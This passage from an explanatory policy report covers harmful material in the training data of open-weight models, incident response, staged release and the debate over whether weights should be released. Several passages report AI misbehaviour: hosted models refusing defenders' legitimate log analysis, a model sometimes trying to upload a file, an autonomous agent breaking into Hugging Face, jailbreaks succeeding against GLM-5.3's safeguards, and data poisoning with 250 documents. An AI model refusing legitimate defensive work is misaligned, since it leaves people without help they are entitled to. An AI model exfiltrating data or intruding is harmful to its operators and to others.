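One response is strict liability, which Gupta proposes for anyone who releases a dataset collected from the web without vetting it. Not knowing what was in the dataset would be no excuse, so developers would have a reason to use the hotlines' hash lists before publishing. But a developer could avoid the rule by not publishing its dataset, which would make the dataset much harder for outsiders to search and might leave more abuse images undiscovered. The Stanford team could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had made its list public.

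Another reply is a safe harbour, which protects people from liability if they follow certain steps. In July 2025 the American senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, that would have a government standards agency write voluntary guidance on finding CSAM in training data and removing it. The bill would also limit the liability of developers who follow the guidance. In November 2025 Britain's government proposed a narrower exemption, which would let approved developers and child-safety groups test whether a model can generate abuse images. The EU regulation similarly allows testing of whether a system complies with the ban, but only where national law recognises such a defence.

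The American bill fits this problem best because it protects searching a dataset, while the British and European exemptions mainly cover testing a finished model. A good safe harbour would cover finding the material, reporting it to a hotline and keeping only the records that investigators need. It should not cover a developer who finds abuse images and keeps distributing the model without telling anyone. This protection would do victims very little harm, since the developer would otherwise have had the same images without knowing it.

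## How should a developer respond, step by step?

A developer that searches its training data needs a plan for what it might find. Security teams have incident response plans for break-ins and data leaks, but these usually assume that the team controls the affected computers. The developer of an open-weight model controls its own servers and datasets but not the copies other people run, so it has to do much of the useful work before release.

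### The usual phases

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance on incident response. The current version, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), sorts the work into six functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, Detect covers noticing and confirming an incident, and Respond and Recover cover what follows. The 2012 version treated the work as a cycle for a separate team, because incidents were fairly rare and usually over in a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so Nelson and colleagues want teams to share lessons as they learn them instead of waiting until recovery is over.

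Suppose an intruder enters a hospital's network with a stolen password. Staff notice strange log-ins (detection) and disconnect the affected machines so that the intruder can't reach others (containment). They delete the intruder's software and close the stolen account (removal, which NIST calls eradication), restore the machines from clean backups (recovery), and write a report on what went wrong (review). Preparation is everything they did beforehand, such as making the backups and deciding who may shut down a ward's computers.

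Preparation and review work as well for an open-weight model as for a closed one, since neither requires access to other people's copies. Detection is only partly possible, because the developer can search its own data but can't monitor how people use the weights. It therefore relies on tests of public derivatives and on reports from outsiders. Nelson and colleagues advise every organisation to have a way of receiving such reports and to take them seriously.

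The other phases mostly affect only the developer's own systems. To contain the problem, the developer can close its download page and withdraw its hosted version of the model, but people who already have copies can still share them. It can remove the material from its own datasets. To recover, it can publish a corrected model, though other people may ignore it.

### Plans written for AI developers

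*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response to AI models. Its plan covers preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. If the developer detects a danger while monitoring, it can block certain users, limit the number of requests, switch off features or filter outputs, forbid some uses, or shut the model down. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, people use a model to destabilise a small country's government, and the developer cuts the number of prompts per hour for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

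These steps all require the developer to control access to the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams say that their plan does not apply to open models, for which the restrictions are "largely unenforceable". Zhang (2026) makes the same distinction between hosted and downloaded models in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. In another scenario by O'Brien, Ee and Williams, someone leaks the weights of one company's model, and people use it to break through the safeguards on a second company's hosted model. The second company takes its own model offline until it has better defences, but nobody in the scenario does anything about the leaked weights.

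In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai sort open models into three zones by risk. A developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, should restrict a yellow-zone model or release it in stages, and should hold back a red-zone model. If a model moves into the red zone after release, they write, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses", because nobody can reverse the release.

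Concordia AI and Z.ai describe several responses. Researchers can trace derivatives to the original model and mark AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. Hosting sites and deployers can check who their users are and monitor what they do. Developers can test public derivatives, watch for abuse of similar hosted models, and share early warnings. Concordia AI and Z.ai add that every company that adapts, hosts or builds on a model needs its own procedures, and they cite proposals for developers to prepare emergency plans.

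These aims are reasonable, but they do not give a developer a plan to follow when it finds harmful material. Concordia AI and Z.ai do not say who decides that a released model has become unacceptable, whom the developer should call, or how quickly a hosting site should act. Tracing can find copies of the model but does not stop them from spreading. Monitoring by hosting sites could do more, but Concordia AI and Z.ai note that a model's use restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. Their red lines also concern what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, so a list of patients or a set of abuse images in the training data would not by itself put a model in the red zone.

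The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* also describes only modest benefits from acting after release. Stopping downloads can slow a model's spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. The paper rates choosing the training data carefully among the most important measures, along with giving auditors full access to the model so that they can measure its risks before the developer decides whether to release it.

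### Records of what went into the model

After harmful material is found, the developer first has to establish whether it used the material to train the released model. It may have filtered the material out before training, or used it in a different model. Without good records, it may have to assume that every model it has released was trained on the material.

A useful record lists each item's web address, the date it was collected, a hash of its contents and the training runs that used it. This doesn't have to take up much space. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so hashes for five billion items would fill about 160 gigabytes, and addresses of 100 characters each would add another 500 gigabytes. For pictures, the developer should also store a perceptual hash, so that when a hotline later adds images to its list, the developer can compare them with the record without downloading anything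 again.

The record should also show how often and at what points in training the model saw each item, since both affect memorisation. The timing can make a repair cheaper too. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, and can restart from the last copy saved before the harmful item first appeared. If the item appeared *k* times at random points, the average share of the run that they must repeat is

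*k* / (*k* + 1).

A developer who retrains from the last checkpoint before the harmful item first appeared has to repeat, on average, half the run if the item appeared once and 91% if it appeared ten times, assuming the data was in random order. The developer also has to repeat any later fine-tuning.

Only a few people should be able to read such a record, because a thief could use it to find any working keys and abuse images in the data.

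### What Amazon found before training

A developer that finds harmful material before training can keep it out of the model. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes how Amazon did this in 2025. Amazon compared data gathered for AI training with hashes of known abuse images, removed everything the scan flagged, and reported it to the American clearinghouse NCMEC. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports that year, most of them from Amazon, up from 67,000 in 2024.

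Nearly all of Amazon's reports were false alarms. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley the following April, Amazon (2026) said that the scan had flagged 1,098,047 items and that human reviewers had confirmed 4,376 of them, about one in 250. It withdrew the other reports. The company had set the scan to flag doubtful matches so that it would miss less.

That rule was sensible for removal, because Amazon had scanned billions of items and losing a million harmless ones hardly affected the training data. But it worked poorly for reporting, because NCMEC received about 250 reports for every real image. A developer can remove every possible match immediately and have trained reviewers check the doubtful ones before reporting them. It should report the clearest matches without waiting, because a child may still be in danger.

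The reports also left out where the images came from. Fallon McNulty, who runs NCMEC's reporting line, told Bloomberg the reports were "inactionable" because her staff could not get the images taken down or help the police find anyone. Amazon said in January 2026 that it did not have this information. By April it had identified web addresses for confirmed images where it could and sent them to NCMEC. According to McNulty, other AI companies sent far fewer reports but included details the police could use. A developer that keeps each item's web address from the start can avoid that delay.

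In April 2024, several large developers, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to detect, remove and report abuse material in their training data (Portnoff, 2024, *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report*). The companies report on their own progress, and Thorn publishes the results without auditing them.

Each kind of material needs its own scan. Medical records are harder to recognise than keys, since a name next to an illness may come from a novel or a news story. The developer should repeat the scans just before release, because hash lists and scanners may have improved while the model was training.

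### Staged release

A developer can keep its ability to correct a model a little longer by offering a hosted version before publishing the weights. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners tested the model in the meantime, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports, and Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as its reason for such a delay.

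KIberblick concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. Z.ai said it had added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these measures, only the training changes the weights. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but their result is consistent with the research on how easily people can undo safety training.

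Z.ai was worried about the model's abilities, not its training data. For harmful data, a delay mainly gives the developer more time to find it, and two weeks is short. The Stanford team spent about three months on LAION-5B, which was public. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small trial. Cohere saw Qwen3.8-Flash-Next try to upload a file in fewer than one call in 100,000, so partners who made 10,000 calls would have had at most about a 10% chance of seeing it. A public hosted service might produce several cases a week, though someone would have to notice them in the logs. A long public trial therefore seems better suited to this problem than a short private one.

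A delay is also less useful if an earlier open model was trained on the same material. KIberblick notes that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2. Anything harmful in that model's training data therefore went into both.

### Contacts and decisions to arrange beforehand

Before release, the developer should find out whom to contact at the main hosting sites, the companies that run the model for customers, a child-protection hotline and the relevant government agencies. It should ask the largest deployers for a contact address that someone checks every day. Customers with paid support contracts can also agree in advance to act on a warning within a set time.

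The developer should ask each hosting site whether it can block a file by its hash. Civitai told Portnoff in 2024 that it adds the problematic models it removes to a list that automatically blocks them from being uploaded again. But one site's list doesn't block uploads to other sites, and models deleted from Civitai have reappeared on Hugging Face.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams advise developers to arrange a fallback for customers who depend on a model. For an open model, this could be an older version that the developer has checked and can recommend the same day. The developer should also decide who may delist a model without calling a meeting, because finding someone with that authority on a Sunday may take much longer than deleting the page. Nelson and colleagues say an organisation's written policy should name the people who can shut systems down.

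### An invented case: the first day

In this invented case, a lab released a model six months ago that reads and produces both text and images. People have downloaded it 400,000 times and published about 300 derivatives. Four hosting companies offer it, and the lab also hosts it. While preparing data for its next model, the lab scans the old training data with better tools. It finds 40 pages containing a working key to a company's cloud storage, one page with a clinic's list of 1,200 patients and their diagnoses, 60 images that match a hotline's list of known CSAM, and two copies of a protocol for making a dangerous pathogen. The lab's records show that it trained the released model on all of this material.

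The lab puts one person in charge and preserves its training records, logs and scan results. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, a proposal published on an online forum, puts this step first so that a preferred explanation does not become the official one before anyone has checked it. The exception is the images, which staff do not open or copy.

Nelson and colleagues advise teams to rank incidents by risk instead of handling them in order of arrival. Here the lab deals with the key first, because a stranger could already be using it and the fix takes minutes. The lab reports the key to the issuer, which cancels it, making it useless in all 400,000 copies by evening. The owner also checks the account's logs for signs of intruders.

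The lab sends the image matches and their web addresses to the hotline, and locks the files. The hotline's staff confirm the matches, start getting the images taken down, and tell the lab whether to keep or destroy its own copies. The lab's lawyers check which other reports the law requires.

The clinic may not know that its list is public, so the lab calls to ask it to take the page down. The lab also adds a filter to its hosted version that blocks the patients' details. For the protocol, the lab limits knowledge of it to a few people, filters the subject on the hosted version, and calls a government biosecurity specialist.

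All four kinds of material went into the same weights, so one decision about downloads covers them all. The abuse images are reason enough to remove the weights that day. The lab removes the weights before announcing anything, because an announcement would prompt some people to save a copy. It leaves the model's page up with a short notice that the training data contained harmful material and that details will follow within a week.

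### The first week

The lab asks the four hosting companies to switch their customers to an older model that the lab has checked. The switch protects everyone who uses the model through those companies. The lab also sends model-sharing sites the hashes of the weights files and asks them to block new uploads of those files. Finally, it writes to the makers of the most popular derivatives, who together probably reach most people using a derivative.

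The developer then publishes a fuller notice listing cancelled credentials, medical records, abuse images and "restricted biological information", without disclosing where any of it was. The clinic writes to its patients.

Only some of the material is worth testing. Staff don't need to check whether the model can print a cancelled key. For each patient, they prompt the model 3,000 times with the text that came before the diagnosis in the training data. If the diagnosis never appears, the chance of getting it on one try with that prompt is probably below one in 1,000. A different prompt might still produce it, so the clinic should write to patients without waiting for the results.

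The lab does not test for the abuse images, because that would mean trying to generate them. The government's specialists test whether the model can explain the protocol, and whether it gives more help than a search engine would. If the model had also been trained on hundreds of papers on related methods, it might be able to explain most of the protocol without those two copies.

### The first quarter

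The lab then trains a corrected model from the beginning, without any of the material and with a broader filter for dangerous biology. Restarting from a saved copy would on average avoid less than 2% of the work, because the 60 images were scattered through the training run. The lab could use unlearning on its hosted version until the new model is ready, but publishing the unlearned weights might help people work out what it had removed. It releases the new model with many other changes to make the removed material harder to identify.

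Most holders of the old weights will probably not delete them. The lab passes patients' erasure requests to the deployers it knows. Once the hotline agrees, the lab destroys its copies of the images, then checks whether it trained any other models on them. The remaining protection against misuse of the protocol comes mainly from outside the AI field, such as from companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

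Nelson and colleagues say a team should declare recovery complete when it meets set criteria, and then write a report on the incident and its lessons. A hospital can wait until every affected machine is clean, but a lab can't replace every copy of the weights that people have downloaded. It could reasonably close the incident when the issuer has cancelled the key, the clinic has written to the patients, the hotline has what it needs, and the corrected model is available and hosting companies have switched to it. The notice should stay up indefinitely, because people will keep finding the old weights. The report should explain why the scans before training missed the material, and the lab should publish as much of it as it safely can.

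The table summarises the responses to each kind of material.

| Material | What works | What helps partly | What does nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live key | The issuer cancels it | Filtering hosted outputs until then | Retraining or delisting after the key is cancelled |
| List of patients | Nothing, for existing copies | Taking down the original page, warning patients, filtering, delisting, a corrected model | Deleting the list from the dataset, for anyone using the old weights |
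| Abuse images | Retraining without them, for new models only | Reporting them to a hotline, delisting, blocking uploads by hash | Output filters, for the objection that the images shaped the weights |
| Dangerous protocol | Nothing known, for existing copies | Screening DNA orders, filters on hosted versions, delisting, filtering the next model's data | Unlearning or licence terms, against a determined user with the old weights |

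### What a downstream deployer should do

A downstream deployer is a person or organisation that runs or builds on a model someone else released. Suppose a pharmacy chain has fine-tuned the invented lab's model to answer customers' questions. The chain should already have recorded which file it started from, along with the file's hash, and signed up for the lab's notices. It should also have kept its fine-tuning data and scripts, so that it can fine-tune a corrected model in days instead of months.

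When a notice arrives, the pharmacies first check whether they have an affected version, perhaps under another name. They control access to their own service, so they can use all the restrictions that O'Brien, Ee and Williams proposed for hosted models. They can filter out answers that put a person's name next to a diagnosis, limit how many requests each customer can make, or switch the service off. They can also search old answers for patients' details and tell the lab what they find. They should not try to make the model produce abuse images.

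Until a corrected model is ready, the right response depends on the material. An access key that has been cancelled is no reason to stop using the model. If the training data contained patient records, a company might keep using the model with a good filter and a few trusted users. If the model explains a dangerous protocol and filters can't reliably prevent this, a host that offers it to the public should withdraw it. For abuse images, it is better to switch to another model, even if the old one never produces anything illegal.

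After switching, the pharmacies should delete the old weights from their servers and backups, and warn anyone they gave a derivative to. If the corrected model relies on unlearning, they should test it again after fine-tuning, because training on their own harmless data could bring the material back.

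## Does the lack of revocation argue against releasing weights?

If the invented lab had offered the model only on its own servers, it could have replaced the model for every user within a day and avoided most of its work. Some people conclude that developers should be slower to publish weights. Others reply that open models are valuable partly because nobody can take them away.

### The case for a stricter test

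Developers find some errors in their training data only after release, when they can still correct a hosted model but not the downloaded copies of an open one. The same error will therefore usually do more harm in an open model, so a developer should want stronger evidence of safety before publishing weights than before starting a hosted service.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) accepts the factual part of this argument. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* goes further and recommends that open models face extra scrutiny at a lower level of dangerous ability than hosted ones. It notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them after release.

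Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice available its option value. Suppose a developer could publish a finished model now or host it for a year first. The following figures are invented. Waiting costs the public $10 million, because researchers and businesses go without the weights for a year. If someone discovers serious harmful material in the training data during that year, the harm comes to $300 million if the weights are already public, and $20 million if the developer can correct the model before publishing it. Waiting therefore saves $280 million if there is a discovery and nothing if there isn't. Write *p* for the chance of a discovery during the year. In millions of dollars, waiting is worthwhile when

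*p* × 280 > 10,

which means when *p* is above about 3.6%. At 5%, the expected saving is $14 million, so the developer should wait. At 2%, it is $5.6 million, so the developer should publish.

Delaying the release of a model's weights prevents almost no harm if the material in its training data is a leaked key, which the issuer can cancel, but could prevent a great deal if it is a list of patients or a method for growing a pathogen.

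Waiting also helps only if someone finds the problem in that time. If the developer doesn't search its data, or if no one would find the problem until the third year, the public loses $10 million for nothing. When the year ends, the developer faces the same choice, usually with a lower chance of a new discovery, since people tend to find the most obvious problems first. The argument therefore supports a staged release (see "How should a developer respond, step by step?") better than it supports keeping a model closed forever.

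A developer could apply a stricter standard before releasing weights by searching the training data more thoroughly and testing the model after deliberately fine-tuning it for harmful uses. The standard can't be proof of safety, because a developer that required it would never release anything. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

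### Measuring the added risk

Supporters of open release object that this argument includes harm that would happen anyway. They want to know a release's marginal risk, which is how much risk it adds beyond that from sources already available, such as other models, search engines and textbooks. Zhang takes the concept from a 2024 paper by Kapoor and colleagues.

The decision in the example can change if similar open models would cause most of the harm anyway. Publishing this one might then add $60 million in harm instead of $300 million. Waiting would save only $40 million, so the developer should publish unless the chance of a discovery is above 25%.

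OpenAI made such a comparison when it tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. According to Zhang, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models on a test of practical biology knowledge. But other open models of the time, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well, so someone planning to misuse gpt-oss already had alternatives. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add to biological risk.

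The comparison needs a baseline, and people can reasonably disagree about which existing models and sources to include. Small increases can also add up, as Bengio and colleagues warn. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 10%, the final risk would be about 2.6 times the original, although every developer could truthfully say its own model had added little.

For material in training data, the baseline can also change after release. While a clinic's patient list is still on the web, a model that has memorised it adds fairly little risk. Once the clinic takes the page down, the model may be the easiest remaining source. The comparison hardly helps for abuse images, because a victim whose pictures were used to train one model doesn't benefit from the existence of others.

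### Whether openness helps people find the problem

Openness can make people more likely to notice harmful material in training data, as it did with LAION-5B, and a developer can't correct a problem that nobody has noticed. A closed developer with the same images in its data might never look for them, or might find them and remove them from the next model without telling the public.

This is a better argument for publishing data than for publishing weights. The Stanford team searched a list of links and did not need the model. Outsiders who have only the weights can test only for material they already suspect is there. Still, the weights make some discoveries much easier, as the research on memorised books shows. Bengio and colleagues think someone is more likely to find a model's flaws if more people can study it, but say this is not guaranteed.

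A developer could publish its training data but keep the weights on its own servers. Outsiders could then search the data, and the developer could still correct the model. But this would publish any harmful material directly, and nobody could recall copies of the data either. Giving independent auditors private access to the data and weights avoids that problem, though a few auditors will probably miss things that thousands of outsiders would find.

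### The case for access that nobody can revoke

A company that can correct a model for all its users can also withdraw it from them. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to let any foreign national use two of its hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

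According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The company complied, but objected that such a narrow flaw did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

As a recall, this worked far better than anything a developer could do with downloaded weights. It also shows why some people don't want to depend on a hosted model. The government may have had a good reason, but customers had no way to judge it and no time to prepare. People running a downloaded model could have kept working that evening.

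Customers can also lose access to a hosted model because the developer raises the price, retires it or goes out of business. Governments have similar worries about depending on foreign companies. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the French developer Mistral AI presents its open models as a way to make France more independent in AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists distributing power and reducing single points of failure among the benefits of open weights.

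Contracts and laws could limit the power to revoke without abolishing it. For example, a developer could promise customers six months' notice before retiring a model. Such a promise would not have prevented the June shutdown, because the government ordered it. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process would make sudden or arbitrary shutdowns less likely, though some users, particularly in other countries, would still not want to rely on it.

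A downloaded model gives less independence than it may seem to, because it doesn't improve, and a business that needs up-to-date abilities still depends on the developer to publish the next version. Access that nobody can revoke also protects a person making abuse images as much as it protects a hospital.

### GLM-5.2 at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, carried out by an autonomous AI agent, gave supporters of open models a practical example. To work out what the agent had done, Hugging Face's staff wanted a model to read logs full of attack commands and malicious code. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that leading hosted models blocked these requests because their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. They could run it on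 computers the company controlled, so the sensitive data stayed inside the company.

Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London argued that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. The attacking agent was built with OpenAI's technology, according to TechRadar's *In a twist of irony*, and OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted security teams fuller access to its models. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the firm Robert W. Baird, concluded that companies should choose more carefully who gets such access rather than remove their safeguards.

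Both responses are sensible. Hugging Face's staff might not have needed GLM-5.2 if OpenAI had approved the company before the attack. But a less prominent company might never get approval, and a company under attack can't wait long for it. The case is good evidence that defenders benefit from having at least one capable model that no provider can refuse them. It is weaker evidence that developers should release the weights of every new model, since one was enough here.

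Attackers can run GLM-5.2 too. Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful method, while a defender has to guard against all of them. Zhang also cites an early poll of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in the short term. One well-handled incident isn't enough to show whether open models help defenders more than attackers.

### Where institutions stand

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not recommend a particular policy on open release. Bengio and colleagues say that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models not capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. They also say that developers should assess the risks before publishing weights, including what people could do with the model after fine-tuning it.

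The US government has asked more of closed American models than of open ones. On 4 August 2026, the White House showed AI companies a framework for testing advanced models before release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the reviews would be voluntary and would not cover open models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, specified that the exemption was for open models made by American companies. Xinhua (2026), the Chinese state news agency, added in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* that an exempt model might still face review if its abilities improved sharply.

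The government tests the models that developers can withdraw and exempts those they can't, which is the opposite of what the option-value argument recommends. The exemption might be reasonable if American open models are too far behind the best closed ones to add much risk. Outsiders can't check whether that was the reasoning, because the framework was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

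Chinese open models have had a less friendly reception. SiliconANGLE described reports in July that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using them. TechRadar reported that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies opposed restrictions, and members of their association argued that a ban on downloads would weaken American start-ups without stopping the models from spreading. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition".

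Any American licensing requirement for publishing weights might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system anyway.

China's leaders have encouraged open models while keeping the power to restrict them. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping said that countries must "encourage open source and openness", then turned to keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that the government has not decided how to balance the two goals, although some observers took Xi's call for openness as an unconditional endorsement. Webster thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could plausibly lead to tighter control. Mark Witzke, a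 scholar of US–China technology policy quoted by Shen (2026), expects that China may judge some future models too dangerous to release, especially as open weights.

Chinese officials have also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) describes their meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. A proposal for new export controls followed. In October, The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply, but was not doing so. Foreign start-ups feared losing models they depended on. Export controls could keep new versions from them, but the copies they had already downloaded would keep working.

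### DeepSeek's separate test for open weights

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has adopted something close to the stricter test. Under a policy it published on 3 December 2026, it decides separately whether to offer a model as a hosted service and whether to publish the weights. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek assesses each model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The conditions for publishing the weights depend on how the model compares with existing models in each area.

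| The model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
| At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the best closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| At or above the best closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

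When DeepSeek may publish a model's weights, it tests the model without the safety filters on its servers. Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* that people who download the weights don't get those filters.

The policy effectively turns marginal risk into a rule, and it has the same weakness. Whenever any developer publishes a stronger open model, DeepSeek's next model can be more capable before it needs the committee's approval. The policy also leaves much to the company's judgement. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) notes that it sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full safety analyses. Liu doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

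The larger gap for harmful training data is that all four areas concern what a model can do or might be used for. A model that had memorised a thousand medical records could still be weaker than existing open models in all four, and so qualify for the easiest route to publication.

### What the two sides disagree about

Almost everyone accepts that downloaded copies of a model cannot be recalled. People disagree about how much that matters, partly because they make different guesses about things nobody has measured well.

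Nobody knows how often serious material comes to light only after a release. The abuse images in LAION-5B and the working keys in Common Crawl show that it happens, but nobody has counted the models with and without such problems. Planted data may be especially easy to miss. In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which as few as 250 malicious documents made a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. Someone who thinks many models contain undiscovered problems like this would put *p* well above the 3.6% in the example, while someone who trusts modern scanning and data filtering (see "Can the material be removed from the weights?") would put it lower.

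People also disagree about whether small obstacles reduce misuse (see "What does a recall achieve once copies have spread?"). If they do, delisting a faulty model prevents some harm, so publishing it was a less serious mistake than it first appeared. But withholding a model would then also prevent some harm, even if a determined person could find another. Supporters of open release therefore contradict themselves if they rely on delisting to limit the damage but dismiss every restriction on release as pointless.

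The advantage of a hosted model also depends on whether its developer corrects the problems it finds. OpenAI replaced the faulty GPT-4o update within days, but users could see that problem. Amazon reported the abuse images it found before training, as American law required. There is much less evidence about what closed developers do when they find harmful material in an existing model's training data that outsiders can't see and the law doesn't require them to report. Open developers can be slow as well. Runway took eight months to remove Stable Diffusion 1.5.

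In the example, if the developer would correct only half of the serious problems discovered, the chance of a discovery would have to be above 7.1%, not 3.6%, to justify waiting. If it would correct none, the public would go without the weights for a year and get no protection.
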